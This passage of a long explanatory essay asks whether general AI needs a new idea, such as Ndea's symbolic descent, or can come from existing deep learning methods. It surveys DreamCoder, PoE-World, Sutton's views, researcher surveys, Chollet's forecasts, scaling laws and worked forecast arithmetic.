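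Ellis and colleagues tested how much the network and the library learning each contributed by removing one or the other. The full system always solved the most new tasks. In drawing pictures and planning towers of blocks, it solved nearly all of them, while none of the alternatives passed 60 per cent. One alternative had no network and tried up to 400 million programs per task over 24 hours. The network also led to deeper libraries, because a system that solves more tasks has more solutions to compress.

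So DreamCoder needs its network to speed up the search, and only indirectly to acquire knowledge. The network learns to predict which functions are worth trying, and the library stores the functions themselves as code that a person can read. In tasks about curves, the search chooses the form of an equation, such as a quadratic, and gradient descent fits its constants in addition to training the network.

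Growth stalls because each remedy for the combinatorial explosion has its own limits. The computation needed to rewrite programs grows exponentially with the number of steps allowed, so the researchers capped the steps at three. Starting from a minimal set of functions from the 1959 version of Lisp, DreamCoder needed about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, to solve 20 beginner programming exercises. The result was still impressive, because DreamCoder had reinvented most of the standard toolkit for working with lists.

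DreamCoder also learned one subject at a time, from tasks with neat symbolic solutions. Ellis and colleagues wrote that common sense and natural language would require "much more innovation". They also doubted that learning so much from such a small starting library was the best route to AI, and recommended giving future systems richer ones. Their results therefore don't provide a method that others could simply scale up.

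### Newer systems lean on language models

Later researchers have made library learning more efficient, partly by adding language models. *VeriBase* (2026) describes Stitch, which finds shared pieces of code more efficiently, and LILO, which combines Stitch with a language model that helps write the programs. DreamProver uses similar waking and sleeping phases to build a library of lemmas, which are intermediate results it can reuse in mathematical proofs.

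Compressing old solutions may not produce the best library for new problems. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies learners that must form abstractions without knowing which tasks will come next. It cites earlier research in which DreamCoder's kind of learning only partly explained how people reuse abstractions.

Other researchers use programs as world models, which predict what will happen after an action. WorldCoder searched for a single Python program to describe a whole environment, an approach that had not worked beyond simple grid and text worlds. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divided the work among hundreds of small programs, which a language model writes after seeing a short recording of a game. One program might predict how fast the player moves when a key is pressed, and another that touching a skull is fatal.

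PoE-World combines their predictions by multiplying them, so that the probability of an outcome *o* is proportional to

*p*₁(*o*)^*w*₁ × *p*₂(*o*)^*w*₂ × …

where *p*₁ is the first program's probability for the outcome, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on. Suppose one program gives a skull an 80 per cent chance of moving left and 20 per cent of moving right, with a weight of 1. A second gives 30 and 70 per cent, with a weight of 2. The products are 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 and 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098, so the combined prediction is 42 per cent left and 58 per cent right. Gradient descent sets the weights, and the system deletes programs whose weight is close to zero.

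In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where a player must take many actions before scoring, PoE-World with a planner was the only method tested that scored any points. It collected the key after a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames that earned no points. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored zero after 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World did better than the other methods when data was limited, but lost by an average of 12 points. PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps. The researchers also had to adjust the object detector by hand for each game, so turning images into symbols remained a separate problem.

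The games of ARC-AGI-3 allow a more direct test of whether simpler programs help. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent keep a Python model of each game and check it against all previous observations. A script repeatedly prompted the agent to replace special cases with general rules, as a rough substitute for minimising description length. The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58 per cent with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41 per cent with GPT-5.4.

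That experiment couldn't show which part of the design helped, so Rodionov (2026) added the parts one at a time in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. All versions could run Python, but the simplest only had to keep a written description of the game. With GPT-5.5, this simplest version beat the one that had to maintain a program. Adding instructions to simplify the program improved the score in three of four settings. The complete design, which added checks against past observations, always scored highest, though sometimes narrowly. Using a stronger model often made more difference than changing the design.

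With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the version with a written description finished every level, using 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. The model was released after the public games, so its training data may include them, and Rodionov did not test it on private ones. Still, a preference for short programs appears to help a strong language model but not to be essential.

In LILO, PoE-World and Rodionov's agents, a language model writes the programs. Program synthesis has thus been moving towards deep learning, the opposite of what Ndea now proposes.

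### From merging with deep learning to replacing it

Ndea described its purpose differently when it launched in January 2025. In its launch text, which Y Combinator still displays, the laboratory set a "first goal to merge deep learning with program synthesis". Its name combines the Greek words *ennoia*, intuitive understanding, and *dianoia*, logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports that the founders considered the two methods equally crucial and compared program synthesis at the time to deep learning in 2012.

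In April 2026, Ndea's X account quoted Chollet as trying to build "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", but in June the account's description was still "Deep Learning-guided Program Synthesis". In February, the laboratory had advertised for someone to use deep learning to guide its search. Hocquette (2026), in *Research Positions in Program Synthesis at Ndea*, described the goal as combining logic-based reasoning with guided search, and sought people interested in bridging symbolic and neural approaches.

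These descriptions are compatible if they concern different parts of the system. A program could replace the network as the finished model, while another network guides the search for that program. Summify's notes support this reading because they compare Ndea's principles to deep learning guiding a search. But Ndea has not said how much its search would depend on a network, and the plan may have changed since the launch.

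Ndea has not published an algorithm, code or test results for symbolic descent, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works. Chollet himself gives it low odds of success. Ndea's posts in the first half of 2026 are mainly job notices and episodes of *Abstract Synthesis*, its podcast about papers on program synthesis. The guests include Ellis on DreamCoder and Piriyakulkij on PoE-World. One episode features a paper by Céline Hocquette, who works at Ndea, but it dates from August 2024, before the laboratory launched.

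### Two ways symbolic descent could succeed

Symbolic descent might work without any essential neural part. Engineers could then remove every network, and the system would still learn new subjects with reasonable resources. Its knowledge would not come from gradient descent, and somebody would have had to invent the symbolic method. A general AI built this way would lie outside both prosaic theses, though it would not prove that deep learning could never have produced one.

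The disputed case is one where the search is still feasible only because of a trained network. DreamCoder is an example. The first placement question, whether the system acquires its knowledge by gradient descent, has no single answer for DreamCoder because its symbolic part learns too. Its library grows by compression and its network learns by gradient descent, and removing either makes the system worse. AlphaZero was easier to place because its search kept nothing from one game to the next, so everything it learned about good play went into the network's weights.

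The second question, whether the symbolic part already existed, depends on how symbolic descent works. Ellis and colleagues cite a 2013 system that learned a library by compression and a 2016 system that used a neural network to guide program search. They first combined the two ideas in 2018. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes mixing symbolic search with gradient-based optimisation as standard in the field. If symbolic descent is a larger version of DreamCoder, a defender of the broad thesis can reasonably call it a known addition to deep learning. If it uses a new procedure to avoid DreamCoder's exponential growth in computation, that procedure may be the missing idea, even if it is combined with a neural network.

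Researchers could help to tell these apart by giving DreamCoder's older search the same network, training tasks and computing power as Ndea's system. If the older search did nearly as well, most of the credit would belong to the network and the added computing power. If it fell far behind, the credit would belong to symbolic descent. Neither result would support the narrow thesis unless the network was a language model.

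## Confirmation of the broad thesis or the missing breakthrough

If Ndea or somebody else built general AI by combining a neural network with a search over programs, both camps could claim the success, each with good arguments. They differ mainly over what makes an idea new.

### The case for confirmation

Such a system uses parts that existed long before Christiano defined prosaic AGI, including game-tree search, interpreters and methods for evolving programs. Supporters of the broad thesis therefore expect this kind of system, in which a network guides a search, to work.

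Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, named search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computing power, based on the history of several fields. Many researchers in computer chess tried to build in human understanding of the game, and were dismayed in 1997 when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation.

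Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps over a typical research project, but progress then levels off, while general methods keep improving as computers do.

If he is right, a hybrid of a neural network and search combines the two most dependable methods in AI. But his essay is about which methods have outperformed others. Search and learning could continue to do so without producing general AI.

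### Why Sutton accepts search and rejects symbols

Sutton does not welcome neurosymbolic AI, though that essay might suggest he would. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature* in November 2025, he says that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

The important words are "manually crafted". Tree search is a procedure for finding good moves that works in much the same way for chess, Go or a proof. A rule about which shapes are weak in Go is something a person discovered using such a procedure, and it is useless in chess. Sutton wants developers to build in only "meta-methods", general ways of finding things out. He would leave out even simple notions of space, objects and symmetry, because the world is too complicated for anyone to list all such notions.

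Cyc is the best-known attempt to write such a list. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to state common sense as logical rules, such as "people love their children", and it now holds more than 25 million rules. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who is happy to use symbols where they help, told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Some people don't love their children, and most everyday rules have similar exceptions.

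Sutton's distinction divides the hybrids differently from the word "neurosymbolic". It favours AlphaZero, which learned to play well through search with only the rules of the game built in. It counts against the winner of the 2020 ARC contest, which had 142 handwritten operations, and against CompressARC, whose designers built in the sort of symmetries he warns about. DreamCoder mostly passes because it builds its own library, and symbolic descent would too if it works as Ndea hopes. The robotics researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American that she also wants systems to "invent their own symbolic representation".

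Mao's results also show why people keep adding symbols by hand. One of her systems uses a network to recognise objects in a picture and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She reports that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92 per cent with a hundredth as many. Sutton could accept these results, since he expects built-in knowledge to help at first. He predicts that the advantage disappears once data and computing are plentiful, which an experiment on a fixed task can't test.

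Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The obvious reason is that gradient descent can't pass through an exact reasoning engine. But "incompatible" is too strong, because AlphaZero and AlphaProof learn from the results of their searches.

Neither objection supports the narrow thesis. Sutton distrusts human-made symbols for the same reason that he and Silver wanted agents to learn from their own experience instead of human text.

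### The case for a breakthrough

The argument that a hybrid of old parts cannot be a breakthrough would also rule out deep learning. Artificial neurons date from the 1940s, and researchers were training networks by gradient descent in the 1980s, yet almost everyone regards the success of deep learning in the 2010s as a breakthrough. Combining known parts could produce another, and Knoop said that the missing piece might be as fundamental as deep learning itself.

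The difficulty may also lie in combining the parts. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat described asking GPT-3 to translate an English sentence into Cyc's logical language. The output impressed Cyc's staff until they read it closely and found that, among other errors, it said a date was touching a blue object. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist who studies neurosymbolic AI, told Scientific American that just forcing neural and symbolic components together is pointless. He wants a "conductor" that decides when to use each, and says that one that worked in every field "would be AGI for me". Later models translate far better than GPT-3 did, and Astra wrote solvers without being told when to, so models have since learned part of the conductor's job through ordinary training.

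Better evidence that scaling pretraining left something out comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which tracks the best score on an index combining many benchmarks. The score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up around April 2024. Growth in the length of task that models can complete, a separate measure, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to the rise of reasoning models and the greater use of reinforcement learning.

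The timing matches only roughly, since OpenAI did not preview o1 until September 2024. Even if the connection is real, developers added reinforcement learning to the same kind of network. So the evidence supports the claim that pretraining needed to be combined with another method, but it doesn't show that the other method had to be discrete program search.

Experiments that remove the discrete part give more direct evidence. AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 rating points without its search, and DreamCoder did worse without its library. These results show that the discrete part matters in those designs, but not that every design needs it. In olympiad mathematics, for example, general language models soon reached gold-medal scores without an external search or checker.

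### What AI researchers expect

Most AI researchers seem to agree with the sceptics, at least about scaling. In a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76 per cent of those who answered thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67 per cent of the respondents came from academia and 53 per cent from North America.

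Respondents could have taken "current AI approaches" to mean pretraining ever larger language models, or to include reinforcement learning, tools and search. The panel behind the survey worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing, so people could reasonably have disagreed about whether these were current. "Scaling up" is also narrower than the broad thesis, which also allows developers to improve their methods. Someone who expects a scaled-up relative of AlphaZero to reach general AI could have answered "very unlikely" while still believing the broad thesis.

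Scientific American reported that a large majority of respondents thought neural networks alone were not enough, and that most said AI needs a heavy dose of symbolic methods. The second claim comes from a separate question, in which AAAI (2025) asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques required for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said 50 or more, but only slightly over 55 per cent of the sample chose to answer questions about reasoning. So about 160 people, roughly a third of the 475 in the sample, put the minimum at half or more, and they were interested enough in reasoning to choose the topic.

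"Half symbolic" is also hard to define. Claude Code is almost entirely symbolic if we count lines of code, but almost entirely neural if we count computation. We could also count solved problems. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of its 30 test problems, and its symbolic engine could solve 14 of those 25 without a language model, so by this measure the system might be 56 per cent symbolic.

Other answers suggest that respondents understood symbolic methods loosely. Only 23.7 per cent said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 44.7 per cent agreed that reasoning involves search. Many of those who wanted at least half of the techniques to be symbolic therefore can't have been thinking of a theorem prover. The survey is good evidence that researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but weak evidence of what they thought was missing.

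### Whether the labels cover any success

Both camps can easily claim Astra as support. Marcus saw its symbolic models of the games as vindication, while supporters of the broad thesis can point out that a trained network wrote them. Critics could therefore object that neither side would admit defeat whatever happened. One way to test this objection is to list possible routes to general AI and ask what each side would have to say about them.

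| Route to general AI | Broad thesis | Claim that AI needs discrete program search |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network with no search, solver or interpreter outside it | Confirmed | Refuted, unless a chain of thought counts as a program |
| A language model that writes and runs Python | Confirmed | Confirmed only if any use of an interpreter counts |
| A larger DreamCoder, with a network guiding the search | Confirmed, if the combination counts as known | Confirmed |
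| A new symbolic method that needs no network | Refuted | Confirmed |

The charge is partly right. Both labels can be applied to the two middle routes, where most working hybrids lie. But each side has a route that would refute it, provided that it defines its terms in advance. The broad thesis needs a cut-off date for known methods, since DreamCoder's combination of two older ideas could count as known or new depending on the date. The rival claim needs a definition of program search that excludes some methods. Chollet counted o3's chains of thought as programs, and if every chain of thought counts, even the first route might not refute his claim.

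### Chollet's predictions

Dated predictions are harder to reinterpret, and Chollet has made several.

| Date | Prediction or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Solving the first ARC-AGI would at least open up a new way of programming, in which programs generalise reliably | By February 2026 a reasoning model had passed 96 per cent, and no such way of programming had appeared |
| October 2024 | Deep learning has an intrinsic inability to adapt to novelty | In December Chollet wrote that OpenAI's o-series models had fixed the problem in language models |
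| February 2026 | AI will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | Astra scored 99.9 per cent in September with its provider's harness |
| March 2026 | General AI may arrive by about 2030 | Chollet moved the date forward after Astra |

The first row comes from the ARC Prize announcement, which also described solving the puzzles as being on the critical path to general AI. That may still be true, since a step on the path need not be the last one. But the announcement was wrong about the method, because people solved the puzzles with reasoning models and refinement loops, without needing a new kind of programming.

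Readers quoted Chollet's February forecast in a Hacker News discussion. He had added that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark directly. After Astra's release, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. Whether that is right depends on the harness. With the standard one, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, far from saturation, and the year he had allowed was not yet over.

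The forecast was still good. The best model scored 0.5 per cent in March, and someone who thought deep learning had reached its limit would not have predicted success within a year. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra then led Chollet to bring forward his forecast for general AI.

His errors have consistently been to underestimate what existing kinds of system can do. In 2024 he inferred from the failures of the day that one kind of system could not do something, and within months a system of much the same kind did it. The failure of current models at a task is therefore weak evidence that models of that type can't do it. His view that general AI needs exact, reusable abstractions could still be right, because the models that succeeded had learned to write such abstractions down.

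One of François Chollet's best-known remarks is that OpenAI set back progress to general AI by five to ten years, because the industry then focused too heavily on language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats the remark. It cannot be tested, because nobody can observe what would have happened if researchers had spent the money that went to language models on program synthesis. But it is hard to reconcile with his later forecasts, in which he expected general AI sooner because of an OpenAI model.

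Chollet and his colleagues have also become more careful about what their tests mean. His 2019 paper presented the first ARC as a measure of human-like fluid intelligence. When ARC Prize launched the third version, it said that a perfect score would not prove general AI. This describes a puzzle benchmark more accurately, but it also means no score on the test could settle the argument between the two readings.

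### New algorithms within a continuous trend

People who expect existing methods to suffice often describe progress as continuous, but that progress has to include better algorithms as well as larger models. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

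Outside estimates also give algorithms a large role in AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a given result would take a sixth as much computing next year as it does today, and 1/216 as much in three years. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress to algorithms.

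Kaplan's article also shows that a curve can stay smooth even when methods change. The article plots pretraining loss, which is a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. This loss has fallen steadily at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning comes later, so a developer could invent a much better way to teach a model science or programming without changing the curve.

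The broad thesis has to allow for ordinary invention. These companies already develop new algorithms, so if "no fundamentally new idea" meant no new algorithms, another five years of the same work would refute the thesis even if it led straight to general AI. Hardly anyone on either side would accept that conclusion. It is harder to say where ordinary invention ends and a fundamentally new idea begins.

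One possible way to distinguish refinements of existing methods from a breakthrough is by their effect on the scaling law *L* = *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ. Some improvements save the same proportion of computing at every scale. They lower *a* and leave *b* unchanged, so a developer who lacked them could catch up by using a fixed multiple of the computing. Other improvements raise *b*, so their advantage grows with scale.

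Suppose that an old method has a *b* of 0.04 and a new one has 0.05, and that the two do equally well in a small run, where we set *C* to 1. To match the new method at any larger *C*, the old one needs *C*^1.25:

| Computing used by the new method | Computing the old method needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 |

At the largest scale the old method is no longer a practical alternative, although in principle it would still get there.

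The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, seems to have been an improvement of this second kind. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that it made a huge difference when it replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018, and that its advantage grows with scale. By contrast, a 2022 correction to the scaling laws fixed a mistake in how developers set up their training runs.

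The Transformer came out the year after Christiano's essay defining prosaic AGI. Few people conclude that existing language models therefore depend on a new idea, though on a strict reading they do. The Transformer's main ingredient, attention, was on Christiano's own list of simple mechanisms, and the network still learns by gradient descent, so he would have recognised it as a new arrangement of things he knew.

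If the Transformer was ordinary progress, then so is a guided search that makes a network much more efficient, even one whose advantage grows with scale. To count as the missing breakthrough, symbolic descent would have to change how the system acquires its knowledge, which the Transformer did not do.

### A new method found by existing models

The new method might also come from an AI. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects AI to take over more research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs stop growing, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

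AI models already do some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

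*My picture of the present in AI* gives a much smaller figure for the help from engineering alone. It estimates that AI lets engineers work 1.6 times as fast but makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of the work and experiments also need computing power.

None of this shows that a model can invent a successor to gradient descent, because reproducing a paper means reaching a result that somebody has already found. But a computer can test a new learning method by training a small system and measuring the error, just as it can check the mathematics that models now do well. That makes such methods a more promising target than many other kinds of discovery.

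Suppose a team of language models discovers a symbolic learning method in 2028, and a system built on it reaches general AI without any neural network. Would that mean existing methods had sufficed?

Existing methods would be enough to reach general AI in this scenario, since scaling language models would lead to it with no further insight from people. That is what many supporters of the narrow thesis care about. But the general AI itself would run on an idea that nobody has today. By Christiano's test, people in 2026 could write the code for the research team of language models but not for the general AI it produced.

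Prosaic AGI is defined by how the final system is built, so this case falls outside the definition. Christiano's reason for the definition, which was to let safety researchers start early, also supports excluding the case. They could study the language models that did the research, but they might learn little from this about the symbolic system those models produced. For forecasting a date, however, the case belongs with the narrow thesis, because no human breakthrough is needed.

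ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Results on such tests would bear on this case more directly than puzzle scores do.

### What the classification does to a forecast

Whether general AI needs a breakthrough affects how soon to expect it. The following numbers are only illustrative. Let *q* be the probability that it needs one. If it doesn't, suppose that the chance of general AI within five years is 60 per cent. If it does, suppose that the breakthrough has a 10 per cent chance of coming in any year and that general AI follows at once. The chance that it comes within five years is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and the overall chance is

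(1 − *q*) × 0.60 + *q* × 0.41

The forecast is about 54 per cent if *q* is 0.3 and about 45 per cent if *q* is 0.8. Going from thinking a breakthrough is probably unnecessary to thinking it is probably necessary lowers the forecast by only nine points.

The difference is small because a breakthrough that comes with a 10 per cent chance each year, and works immediately, isn't much of an obstacle. Other assumptions change the result a good deal:

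| Assumption about the breakthrough | Chance within five years if *q* = 0.3 | If *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year, general AI at once | 54% | 45% |
| 10% a year, then two years of development | 50% | 34% |
| 2% a year, general AI at once | 45% | 20% |
| 19% a year, general AI at once | 62% | 64% |

The last row assumes that each year brings two years' worth of research at the original pace, as might happen if AI did much of the work. Needing a breakthrough then no longer delays general AI and even slightly raises the chance of it. This suggests that the assumptions have become inconsistent, because research that fast should also raise the 60 per cent.

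The labels can also make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters both see a 20 per cent chance that today's recipe will suffice, a 50 per cent chance that general AI needs something like a much larger DreamCoder, and a 30 per cent chance that it needs an idea nobody has had. One calls the larger DreamCoder a known addition to deep learning, which makes *q* 0.3. The other calls it a breakthrough, which makes *q* 0.8. The formula above then puts their forecasts nine points apart.

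They can avoid this by giving the larger DreamCoder a probability of its own. If they think it would arrive within five years with a chance of 50 per cent, the total is

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.41

or about 49 per cent, whichever name they use for it.
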